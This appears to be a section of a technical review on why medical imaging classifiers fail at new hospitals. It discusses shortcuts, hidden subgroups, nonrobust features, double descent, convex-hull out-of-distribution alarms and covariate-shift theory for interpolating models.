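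Their medical imaging experiments tested identically trained classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from training, and compared classifiers of skin conditions across skin types. Models with almost the same ordinary test score differed more on some of these stress tests. Similarly, the ten tumour detectors from the WILDS experiments had almost equal accuracy at the training hospitals but widely differing accuracy at the new one.

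If good and bad models score the same on the ordinary test, developers can choose a good one without losing accuracy on that test. But they have to know what else to test. A stress test can use images from another camera, or alter one detail of an image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. It can also compare groups of patients, if the developers know which groups to compare.

### Good averages that conceal a weak subgroup

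Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Suppose a model for detecting collapsed lungs is tested on a set that includes 100 patients with the condition, 80 of whom already have a drain. The model flags 78 of these 80 but only 8 of the 20 without one. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, but it is 40% among the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

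*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model performs differently. This happens because labels are less specific than the diseases they describe. "Collapsed lung" covers large and small collapses, treated and untreated, so a developer who has only that label cannot compute a separate score for each. The study found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

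"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" describes three ways to find unlabeled subgroups on which a model performs poorly. In schema completion, experts add labels for subgroups they can name in advance. In error auditing, someone looks for a recurring type of case among the model's mistakes. In algorithmic measurement, software groups similar images and compares the model's performance across the groups. The study found that even simple algorithmic methods can help, though the groups they find may not correspond to any medical category.

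According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), failures in medical imaging often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic subgroups, and the records stored with the images do not always mark the subgroups that matter. This also limits training methods such as Group DRO, which require the groups to be known or approximated first. The paper proposes CAPRA, a method for finding such subgroups when the records are incomplete.

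Hidden stratification can reduce accuracy at a new hospital even if every type of patient there also appeared in training. If only 20 of the 100 patients in the example had a drain in place when they were X-rayed, rather than 80, the same model would be expected to flag about 52 of them instead of 86.

### Patterns too faint to see

Networks can also use patterns that no radiologist would notice. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied "nonrobust features", which are patterns that predict the diagnosis but point to the wrong one after a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels. In their experiments, each pixel could change by at most 4 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, so an altered image looked almost identical to the original.

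The researchers used five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images, including tissue patches, chest X-rays, ultrasound images and retinal scans. They first trained an ordinary network on each dataset. For every training image that the network classified correctly, they picked a class at random, altered the pixels slightly until the network returned that class, and gave the image the new label. To a specialist, the resulting dataset would look like ordinary images with random labels, because only the faint patterns in the pixels agreed with the labels.

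They trained a second network on these relabelled images and tested it on the original images with their correct labels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) was 81.6% for pneumonia on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.2% on tissue patches, where guessing gives 11%. The faint patterns must therefore carry information about the diagnosis, at least for images from the same source.

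Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to rely less on such patterns. Adversarial training adds a penalty whenever the worst small change to an image alters the network's output. For an image x with label y, the loss was CE(y, f(x)) + 5 × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)). The first term measures the error on the original image. The second measures how far the output probabilities move under the most damaging permitted change δ. The researchers compared these networks with ordinary ones on the original test images and on versions with noise, blur, altered contrast, JPEG compression and other corruptions:

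| Dataset and test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| **Tissue patches, original** | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| **Tissue patches, corrupted** | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| **Retinal scans, original** | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| **Retinal scans, corrupted** | 27.7% | 60.9% |

On most of the five datasets, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 percentage points. Where it reduced accuracy on the original images, the drop was 2 to 12 points. The chest X-rays were an exception to the gains. The adversarially trained network was not the best on corrupted X-rays, and even the network trained only on faint patterns did well. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice of training method depends on where the model will be used. A hospital that expects its images to change may accept lower accuracy on familiar ones.

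This lower test score is compatible with the claim that good and bad models can score equally well. A model can drop fragile features without lowering its score if they only duplicate sturdier ones. But if they add information, as they seem to here, dropping them lowers the score, so ordinary model selection will favour keeping them.

The experiment used synthetic corruptions of 32-by-32-pixel images, which are too small to show much of the detail in a clinical scan, and it included no images from a new scanner or site. Training the ordinary networks on corrupted examples might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't do this. Adversarial training also makes a network's output less sensitive to small changes in general, so its advantage under noise and blur does not prove that nonrobust features caused the ordinary network's losses.

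### When the easy pattern is real

A model can also fail to generalise because it learns a simple, medically valid pattern and then doesn't learn others. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of image of the same 51 slices of prostate tissue, taken from 14 patients. Each slice was imaged once with infrared light and once after applying H&E, the pink and purple stain that pathologists ordinarily use. The infrared images had ten channels, each measuring how strongly the tissue absorbed light at one wavelength, so they contained chemical information that the stain doesn't show. The researchers cut the images into 9,639 matching tiles and trained the same type of network on each version to detect tumour. They tested the networks on patients who weren't in the training data and averaged the results over 15 different splits.

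The infrared networks had an accuracy of 76.4% on new patients, compared with 83.9% for the stained images. Missing information doesn't explain the gap, because a classifier reached 83.2% when trained on artificial stained images that Oh and colleagues generated from the infrared ones with another network. The number of channels doesn't explain it either, since compressing ten channels to three lowered accuracy further.

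The infrared networks had barely used the structure of the tissue. When the researchers averaged each tile into a single set of ten values, removing all shapes and textures, and retrained the networks, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Doing the same with the stained-image networks lowered their accuracy by more than 20 points.

Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit simple patterns before complex ones. The ten average values alone were enough to classify 82.6% of the training tiles correctly. With most tiles already fitted, training did little to make the networks learn what glands and tumours look like. Using the full images raised training accuracy by about another 5 points but did not raise accuracy on new patients, which suggests the networks had fitted the remaining tiles with accidental patterns. In line with this,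 removing the hardest 5% of the training tiles raised accuracy on new patients by 2.4 points. Colour was less informative in stained images, so the networks had to learn texture and shape as well.

A tumour that fills only a small part of a tile hardly changes the tile's average, and the infrared networks were markedly worse at detecting such tumours. General remedies helped little, and some of them penalise simple cues, which is risky when the simple cue is partly correct. The best method that used only the infrared images raised accuracy to 80.4%, while combining those images with artificially stained versions of them raised it to 84.7%.

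The study explains why a network may generalise poorly to new patients, but it did not measure a drop in performance between hospitals, because all the tissue came from one clinic. The pathologists also labelled the tissue using the stained images, which may have favoured the networks trained on those images. Oh and colleagues say the failure is not universal and cite another infrared study in which tissue structure did help, possibly because its labels covered individual pixels instead of whole tiles.

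### Which failures change the image

An OOD detector can respond to a failure only if something about the image differs from the training data. Several of these causes leave no such difference:

| Cause of the error | Does the image look unusual? |
|---|---|
| **A shortcut is missing or has a new form, such as another marker style or contrast** | Yes, so a detector could flag it |
| **A familiar shortcut no longer accompanies the disease** | No |
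| **An underspecified model receives images from a new camera** | Yes, but they look equally unusual if the model copes |
| **The patient belongs to a weak subgroup that was present in training** | No |
| **Noise or blur disturbs nonrobust features** | Yes, if the detector is sensitive to small changes |
| **A small tumour lies in an otherwise ordinary tile** | Hardly |

If a diagnostic model relies on the markers on X-ray films, the same shortcut can fail with or without a warning. A marker style absent from the training data may look unusual to an out-of-distribution detector. But if a hospital puts the marker that accompanied COVID-19 in the training data on all its films, each film may resemble that data while the model overestimates healthy patients' risk of COVID-19.

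A detector built on the model's own features may also miss the differences that the model misses. Oh and colleagues compared 11 measures of model uncertainty, six of them based on distances between features. For each measure, they discarded the tiles with the highest uncertainty and checked how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual results on the rest. The match was worse for the infrared networks with all 11 measures. They suggest this is likely because difficult tissue often differs in subtle ways, such as the shape of its glands, while its overall colour stays similar. A network that has learned little about shape gives such tissue nearly the same features as ordinary tissue, and its confidence stays high.

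## What is the double-descent argument that these models are fragile?

Better data or a different training method might reduce models' reliance on shortcuts and nonrobust features. Daniel Elton's *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020) argues more generally that deep networks fail on unfamiliar inputs because of the way they fit their training data. Elton, who worked on medical imaging at the NIH, based this claim on double descent, a pattern in which a model's test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the model grows.

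### From one descent to two

Statistics textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped curve that falls and then rises as a model gains parameters (adjustable numbers). A model with too few parameters can't represent the real relation between image and diagnosis, so it makes many errors on both training and test images. Adding parameters reduces both kinds of error at first. Eventually the model also fits accidents of the training set, such as a mislabelled film, and test error rises while training error continues to fall. The classical advice is therefore to choose a model near the bottom of the U.

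Deep networks often fit every training example and still predict well, which contradicts this advice. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) combined the two observations in one curve. Test error follows the U up to a peak at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit all its training data, then falls again, typically to below the bottom of the U. "Interpolation" here means fitting every training example exactly, rather than its everyday sense, estimating a value between known ones.

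Belkin and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model computed fixed, random features of each image and learned only the weights for combining them. With 10,000 features, it fitted the training images exactly but could not classify new ones. With more features, its accuracy recovered and overtook that of the best small model. An ordinary network with one hidden layer and ten outputs, trained on 4,000 digits, began to fit its training images exactly at about 40,000 parameters, because each image sets a target for all ten outputs.

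*Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* traces the pattern to work from the 1990s that applied statistical physics to simple classifiers. Belkin and colleagues suggest that it attracted little attention because the peak is narrow and because developers usually stop training when the error on validation data stops improving, which tends to hide the peak.

### Why the error peaks, and why it falls again

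Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, also shows double descent and is simple enough to analyse. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, a tutorial, gives the derivation. Let X be the table of training features, with one row for each of N examples and one column for each of P weights. Let E be the part of the training labels that even the best possible weights leave unexplained, for example because of labelling errors. When there are at least as many examples as weights, the error of the prediction for a new input x, compared with the best possible weights, is

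error = Σᵣ (1/σᵣ) (x · vᵣ) (uᵣ · E)

The vectors vᵣ are perpendicular directions in feature space. The singular value σᵣ measures how much the training inputs vary along vᵣ, and uᵣ describes how that variation is distributed over the examples. The error becomes very large when the training inputs barely vary in some direction, the new input extends far in that direction, and the unexplained part of the labels correlates with the little variation there is.

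Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, and the two training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The correct labels are 1 and 1.01, but the second was recorded as 1.11. A model with two weights can fit both labels exactly only by giving x₂ a weight of 0.11/0.01 = 11 instead of 1. Because the inputs differ by only 0.01, a labelling error of 0.1 causes an error of 10 in the weight. The table shows what happens if we add either a third example, (0, 1) with the correct label 1, or a third feature that has no effect on y and happens to be 0 in the first example and 1 in the second.

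| | Smallest singular value | Fitted weight on x₂ (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Two examples, two weights** | 0.007 | 11 |
| **Three examples, two weights** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Two examples, three weights** | 0.62 | 0.001 |

With more weights than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, converges to the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example, this solution gives the third feature a weight of 0.11 and x₂ almost none. The extreme weight is gone, and the prediction for a new input of (0, 1, 0) is wrong by about 1 instead of 10.

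But the model with three weights has learned almost nothing about x₂. In general, a model can learn the true relation in at most N directions from N examples. If P is larger than N, the formula gains a second term for the part of the relation that the examples don't cover. Extra parameters can therefore prevent the very large errors at the peak, but they can't supply missing information. In the ICLR Blogposts experiments, test error beyond the peak was low on two real datasets but not on a third, about life expectancy.

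Very small singular values are most likely when N and P are about equal. The first training example varies in one direction. Each later example usually overlaps with the earlier ones, so it adds less and less variation in a new direction. When N reaches P, the data vary very little in the last direction. Further examples then add variation in all directions. The tutorial's experiments confirmed this account. The peak shrank or vanished when the small singular values were removed, when the new inputs stayed within the well-covered directions, or when the best possible model left nothing unexplained.

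Something similar happens in neural networks. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) examined the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training error curves as the weights change. Its smallest non-zero eigenvalue vanishes at the threshold, which has much the same effect as a tiny singular value. Suitable regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small, makes the peak fade or disappear.

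### Double descent in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the pattern in a variety of modern deep learning tasks, both when they enlarged a network and when they trained one network for longer. They proposed that the peak depends on "effective model complexity", roughly the number of examples a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly, rather than on the number of parameters alone.

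More data can therefore make a model worse. If a network is well past the threshold, additional examples make the training set harder to fit and can push the network back towards the peak. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a summary of the paper, reports a setting in which 4.5 times as much training data increased the test error. The networks included image classifiers and translation models.

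Wrong labels in the training data raise the peak in test error, and there may be no peak without them. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) repeated one of the early experiments with correct labels and found that test error kept falling past the threshold. A peak appeared when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. However, a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs showed a peak even without added label errors.

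### Elton's argument

Elton draws a conclusion about reliability from these findings. His argument has four steps:

1. Deep networks normally operate past the peak, where they have enough parameters to fit all their training data and still predict well on similar data.
2. In that regime, they work by smooth local interpolation between training examples. They do not extract a few general rules.
3. A model that works only by local interpolation cannot extrapolate, so it is likely to fail on inputs outside its training distribution.
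4. A medical model therefore needs a "warning light" that tells the user when an input lies outside the domain where the model works.

His paper is mainly about a further consequence of the second step. If a network contains no short list of rules, a short explanation of its output can't accurately describe how the network works. He therefore proposed networks that output an explanation with each diagnosis, and a measure of how closely the two are related.

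### Are medical networks past the peak?

A simple parameter count suggests that many of these models are past the peak. Belkin and colleagues expect a model with a single output to need at least as many parameters as training examples to fit them all. DenseNet-121, a network often used for chest X-rays, has about seven million parameters, far more than the 112,120 films in the NIH collection. But not every network is past the peak by this count. ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has about a million images and a thousand classes, so the threshold would be around a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet models had. Belkin and colleagues consider the classical U-shaped curve a better guide in such cases.

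*Examination of the Double Descent Phenomenon in Medical Imaging AI* (Hatoum, 2025), an undergraduate honours thesis at Emory University, is the one study that looked for double descent in medical images. Hatoum trained DenseNet-121 to detect a single disease in chest radiographs, and varied the number of training films, the width of the network, the difficulty of the diagnosis and whether the network had been pretrained on other data. At certain training set sizes the network appeared to be near the threshold, and ten times as many films brought no improvement. Hatoum concludes that medical researchers shouldn't assume a network is past the peak just because it has far more parameters than training examples.

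But a plateau is weak evidence of a threshold. Accuracy can also stop improving because the labels are unreliable or because the films don't show enough to settle the diagnosis. Hatoum also reports that harder diagnoses, such as COVID-19, move the threshold to the right and make the network over-parameterized. That makes sense if the horizontal axis is the number of training films, but if it is network size, moving the threshold to the right would make the network under-parameterized. The 39-page thesis covers only one type of network and one type of image. It is a reason to check where a medical network lies on the curve, but it can't settle the question for medical imaging in general. It also concerns only the first step of Elton's argument, because Hatoum set out to locate the threshold, not to test networks at unfamiliar hospitals.

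Elton wrote that double descent appears to be universal in machine learning. But the review *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* found only a few reports of it in drug discovery and suggested that it may currently have limited relevance to toxicology, where datasets are often small.

### Fitting a curve without learning its rule

Double-descent experiments measure error on new data from the same source as the training data, so they can't show by themselves that a network fails on data from other sources. Elton relies on *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020), an article about brains and artificial networks, to link exact fitting with failure to extrapolate.

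Elton's main example is their illustration of a flexible model fitted to noisy points from a parabola. The model follows the points closely and predicts well between them, but it never captures the global trend, y ∝ x². Elton compares the computation to a nearest-neighbour method, which bases each prediction on the most similar training examples. Suppose such a method has the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). At x = 2.5, halfway between the last two points, it averages 4 and 9 to predict 6.5, close to the true value of 6.25. At x = 10 the nearest point is still (3, 9), so it predicts 9, whereas a model that had learned y = x² would correctly predict 100.

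The parabola is an illustration, but Hasson and colleagues also trained a real network on a sine wave. It had three hidden layers of 300 units and about 180,600 weights, and they trained it on 10,000 points with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as accurately as the sine function itself, but when tested on x between −15 and 15, it predicted poorly outside the training range. They trained a second type of network to continue waves with frequencies from 2.5 to 4.5 Hz, leaving out 3 and 4 Hz. It succeeded at those two frequencies but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6 Hz.

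Hasson and colleagues present this way of learning as a strength. They replaced the sine wave outside the original range with an arbitrary curve and retrained the first network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15. The network predicted well across the whole range, whereas someone who had assumed a sine wave throughout would have been wrong over most of it. They argue that a model rarely needs to extrapolate if its training data cover the world densely and widely enough. As an example of the limits, they say that a network trained on millions of Western faces would probably recognise other Western faces but do poorly on East Asian ones. For a diagnostic model, the comparable remedy would be training data from many more scanners, hospitals and kinds of patient.

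There is also evidence that large networks fit their data smoothly, as Elton's second step requires. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks of different sizes on small photographs, 20% of which had wrong labels. At the threshold, the output changed sharply around each training image. In larger networks it changed more gradually, and the networks confidently predicted each training label over a larger region around the image. The researchers tested this by slightly altering the training images, so the result describes the fit near the training data and not far from it.

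### Brittle models in practice

Elton gives an example from his own work, in which he trained networks to outline the L1 vertebra, the highest in the lower back, on CT scans. A radiologist finds L1 by following the spine down to T12, the last vertebra with ribs attached, and taking the next one. Elton reports that his models tended to be brittle, and suspects that they used a cruder method, such as detecting a bright object in the middle of the image or just above the kidneys. If so, a scan that was centred differently could cause errors.

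He gives no error rates, and the method he describes is a guess. The example also fits his theory imperfectly. "Find the bright object above the kidneys" is a simple rule that applies to every scan, so a network using it would have learned a general rule, though a bad one. Shortcut learning, which doesn't depend on double descent, could equally explain the brittleness.

Elton returned to the subject later that year in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020). He objects that "generalization" usually covers only new data from the training distribution, and uses "extrapolation" for success on a different distribution. One of his examples is a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human experts in the laboratory but performed very poorly in field trials in Thailand, where the lighting was bad, the resolution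 was lower and some images had been stitched together. Another comes from his own earlier work on molecules, in which a model trained on explosives and propellants predicted that a sugar would have a high explosive energy. These cases are good evidence that networks can fail outside their training data, but they don't show that local interpolation was the cause.

### The proposed warning light

Chemists who predict the properties of molecules from their structure call the range in which a model makes good predictions its applicability domain. Elton was surprised that the idea had not spread further in machine learning, and proposed using it in medical AI. A system would compare each new input with the training data and alert the user if the input fell outside the domain.

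As an illustration, he suggested a test based on the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Mathematically, a point x lies in the hull of training points x₁, …, xₙ if it is a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

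Suppose three training scans have the codes (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), where a code is a short list of numbers that summarises an image. A new scan with the code (1, 1) lies inside the hull because it equals half of the first code plus a quarter of each of the others. A scan with the code (3, 3) lies outside because it would need weights of 0.75 on both the second and third codes, which add up to 1.5, more than the total of 1 allowed. The system would warn about this scan, even though each number in its code is within the range of the training scans.

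Elton recommends reducing the number of dimensions first, or applying the test to the network's internal representation. The test would be useless on raw pixels. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but the hull of 10,000 training images has at most 9,999 dimensions. Random noise alone would put almost any new scan outside the hull, even one from the same scanner on the same day.

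A convex hull can also include regions without any training data. If a model was trained on small children and elderly adults, the code of a teenager's scan might lie between the two groups and raise no alarm. The test gives only a yes or no, so it can't distinguish a scan just outside the hull from one far away.

As a second safeguard, Elton proposed that the system attach an uncertainty to every diagnosis and explanation, ideally using a Bayesian neural network, or random dropout, which takes less computation. He compared this to the error bars on a scientific measurement and noted that patients wouldn't trust a doctor who couldn't say how confident he was. The two safeguards are complementary because a scan can be ambiguous even when it lies well within the range of the training data. Elton tested neither safeguard in the paper and left a comparison of methods for defining the applicability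 domain of image models to future work.

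## Does fitting the training data exactly make a model fragile under shift?

Elton assumes that a network fitting its training data exactly works by local interpolation, and that such a network can't extrapolate. Researchers have since examined both assumptions, mostly with linear models and everyday photographs rather than medical images.

### Two meanings of "interpolation"

In work on double descent, interpolation means that a model fits its training data exactly. In geometry, it means that a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation means that it lies outside, which depends only on the input and the training set. A new film can therefore fall inside or outside the hull whether the model is a network that fits every training film or a small one that gets a fifth of them wrong.

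Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion. (The theorem holds in the limit of large d, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

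Even when the data have a simple underlying structure, new points can fall outside the convex hull of the training data. A single number, the angle, describes any point on a circle, yet a new point on the circle always lies outside the hull of the others, because the straight lines between them run through the interior. How likely a new point is to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which can be large even when the data lie on a curve.

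Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues cut patches of increasing size from the centre of images in three standard collections and measured what share of test patches lay inside the hull of the training patches. That share fell roughly exponentially with the number of pixels and was negligible long before the patches reached full image size.

Networks classify many such test images correctly even though almost all of them lie outside the hull, so leaving the hull can't be what makes a network fail. However, the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the result doesn't show that networks work on images from a new hospital. In Hasson and colleagues' sine-wave experiment, the input was a single number, so moving outside the hull was the same as moving away from the training data. An image, however, can lie outside the hull and still closely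 resemble hundreds of training images.

In a short preprint, *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) argues that a model needs spare parameters to behave well outside the convex hull of its training data. If the boundary between two groups of training points is a straight line, its position among the points also fixes it everywhere else. A curve with more parameters can take the same path among the points but bend differently beyond them. However, infinitely many such curves fit the training data equally well, and only the training method determines which one the model learns. Extra parameters therefore allow a good boundary but don't guarantee one, which is much the same problem as the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

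### What this means for a hull-based alarm

A hull-based alarm would go off for nearly every raw image, so it needs the shorter codes that Elton recommended. Balestriero and colleagues' results suggest how short these must be. They passed images through ResNet-18, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, which describes each image with 512 numbers. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

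| | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits (MNIST)** | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| **Small photographs (CIFAR)** | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| **Larger photographs (ImageNet)** | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These were all ordinary test images, so an alarm based on the hull would have falsely flagged 5% to 10% of them with 10 numbers and at least 86% with 30. A short code learned by a network might give different results from numbers picked at random, but Yousefzadeh used a learned 64-dimensional representation and still found the test images outside the hull.

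Very short codes have fewer false alarms but can miss unusual scans. In the earlier example with training codes (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), a scan with the code (3, 3) lay outside the hull. If the system kept only the first number, the training scans would run from 0 to 4, and the new scan, at 3, would raise no alarm. Balestriero and colleagues demonstrated this loss with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others. When they drew the corners in two dimensions with eight popular methods, corners could appear to lie among the others in all eight drawings. The experiments included no images from an unfamiliar source, so they can't show whether any code length would give a useful balance of missed scans and false alarms.

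### Double descent without local lookup

Double descent is weak evidence that a network works by local interpolation, because linear regression shows it too. A linear model applies the same weighted sum to every input, however far that input is from the training data, instead of looking up similar training examples. We therefore can't use double descent to tell whether a network has learned a general rule.

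*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows similar double-descent curves for a linear model and a ResNet-18, and traces double descent back to at least 1989. Wilson's explanation is a "soft inductive bias", a preference for simple solutions that doesn't rule out complex ones. Once a model is large enough to fit the data in many ways, training error no longer distinguishes between those solutions, so the bias determines which one the model learns. Larger networks tend to have a stronger bias of this kind, though he calls the reason an open question.

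One of Wilson's examples is relevant to Elton's parabola, where a flexible model fitted the points but missed the trend. Wilson fits a polynomial with powers of x up to the 15th and penalises the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. If the points lie on a straight line, many such polynomials pass through all of them, but the penalty favours the straight line. That line is also correct far outside the data, so a flexible model can fit the data exactly and still learn a global rule. In his tests on three problems, this polynomial did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every training set size.

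The example is less reassuring when the labels contain errors. To fit the wrong labels exactly, the polynomial has to use its higher powers, which grow very quickly outside the range of the data. Its predictions can then be badly wrong outside that range, even if fitting the errors does little harm between the training points.

Wilson also points to a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model h satisfies

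R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

Here R̂(h) is the error on n training examples, R(h) is the expected error on new ones, and Δ is the range of possible errors, which is 1 for an error rate. P(h) is the weight we assign to the model before seeing the data. If simpler models get more weight, a model that compresses to K bits has a log 1/P(h) of about 0.69K. For a network that makes no errors on 100,000 training films, the expected error is, with 95% confidence, at most about 6% if the network compresses to 1,000 bits and at most about 19% if it compresses to 10,000 bits. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on small photographs.

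The guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the training data. It helps explain why a network that fits its training data exactly can do well at the hospital that supplied the data, but it does not guarantee good performance at another hospital.

Double descent may also matter less in practice than the research on it suggests. Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that there is little evidence that many surprising deep learning phenomena, including double descent, occur in real applications. They value these phenomena mainly as tests for broader theories. Hatoum's inconclusive results on chest X-rays fit this view.

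### Models that don't fit exactly are fragile too

For some simple models, mathematicians can calculate how much error a covariate shift adds. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, begin with ordinary linear regression with more examples than features, which can't fit noisy labels exactly. With n examples, p features and label noise of variance σ², its expected error is

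error = σ² × p/(n − p − 1) × average of (new variance / training variance)

The average runs over the p directions in which the training data vary independently. With 111 examples, 10 features and σ² = 1, the error is 0.1 if nothing changes. If the new data vary ten times as much in five of the ten directions, the average ratio is 5.5 and the error rises to 0.55. The model learned its weights in those directions from small variations, so the weights are imprecise, and larger variations in the new data magnify the resulting errors. A model can therefore be fragile without fitting its training data exactly.

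Tripuraneni and colleagues then analysed regression on random features, the kind of model in which Belkin and colleagues had found a peak in error on handwritten digits. The peak remained at every strength of shift they calculated. Past the peak, adding features never increased the part of the error that comes from chance variation in the training data and random features. It also never widened the gap between the errors under a mild shift and a harder one, as long as the overall scale of the inputs stayed the same. By this account, a model just large enough to fit its training data exactly does worst, and a much larger model that also fits the data exactly is safer.

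They also proved that for models past the peak, the error on shifted data is a linear function of the error on familiar data. If the shift makes the task harder, an improvement on familiar data brings at least as large an improvement on shifted data. They cite experiments with photographs in which each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original test set tended to bring 1.7 points on a shifted one. This pattern doesn't hold for the tumour detectors in WILDS.

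These proofs require inputs that follow a bell curve, a linear relation between inputs and labels, and in most cases no penalty on the size of the weights. If researchers add a penalty and tune its strength on familiar data, the error under a hard shift can again rise over some range of model sizes. Tuning it on shifted data removes the rise, but a developer usually has only data from the training hospitals. The difference also shrinks as the model becomes very large.

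### Why the direction of the shift matters

Some models fit wrong labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible on new data from the training distribution, which researchers call benign overfitting. In linear regression, this requires data with a few "signal" directions of high variance and very many "noise" directions of low variance. The model learns the real relation from the signal directions and fits the labelling errors using the noise directions. Because the errors are spread over so many noise directions, each one contributes only a little, and a new input barely overlaps with the combination the model used.

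A shift can upset this arrangement. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, derived how much. For a model that fits every label with the smallest possible weights, the error caused by labelling noise is, up to constant factors,

V ≈ α(k/n) + β(n/R)

There are n training examples and k signal directions, and R is the effective number of noise directions. If the noise directions all have the same variance, R is simply how many there are. The factor α is the ratio of new to old variance in the signal directions, and β is the same ratio for the noise directions, so both are 1 without a shift. (β describes noise in the images, such as extra grain from a new scanner, and not errors in the labels.) The table uses 100 examples and 10 signal directions:

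| | 1,000 noise directions | 10,000 noise directions |
|---|---|---|
| **No shift** | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| **Noise variance up tenfold** | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| **Signal variance up tenfold** | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| **Signal variance halved, noise variance doubled** | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The formula omits constant factors, so the numbers are useful for comparison but aren't actual error rates. With 1,000 noise directions, a tenfold rise in noise variance makes the error more than five times as large. With 10,000, the error after the same shift is no higher than the smaller model's error before the shift. But extra noise directions give almost no protection when the signal directions change.

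Mallinar and colleagues call a shift malignant if it raises the error and beneficial if it lowers it. The last row shows that the same shift can be either, depending on the number of noise directions. In experiments on small photographs with a linear model that fitted every label, blur was beneficial because it reduced variance in many directions. Added noise was malignant. Blur and noise together helped when there were very many dimensions per training example, but could do harm when there were fewer.

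It is unclear how far this applies to the networks that hospitals use. In simulations, small neural networks followed the theory only when each input had more dimensions than there were training examples. Widening the network made no difference, so adding parameters did not substitute for adding dimensions to the data. When the inputs had fewer dimensions than there were examples, even the "beneficial" shifts raised the error, although less than the malignant ones. Mallinar and colleagues saw the same pattern in image classifiers trained on small photographs.

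A chest X-ray network could fall on either side of this threshold, depending on how much its developers shrink the images. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million dimensions, many more than the 112,120 images in the NIH collection. Shrinking it to 224 by 224 pixels leaves 50,176 dimensions, fewer than the number of images.

Benign overfitting can also persist when a shift changes some directions more than others. In *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that the error shrinks as fast as it does without a shift if the total variance in the noise directions stays similar or falls, and the signal directions don't change too much. It doesn't matter how the new variance is distributed among the noise directions.

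If the variance in the noise directions rises sharply, avoiding an exact fit is not enough to prevent the damage. Tang and colleagues studied ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so needn't fit every label. They constructed cases where its error falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, however strong the penalty. In the same cases, a method that discards the noise directions and then fits an ordinary regression has an error that falls as 1/n. Going from 100 to 10,000 training examples would divide the error by at most about 10 at the slower rate and by 100 at the faster one.

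That remedy works only if the true relation lies mainly in the signal directions. This may not hold for medical images, since Mouton and colleagues found that very faint patterns can carry diagnostic information.

### When larger models do worse

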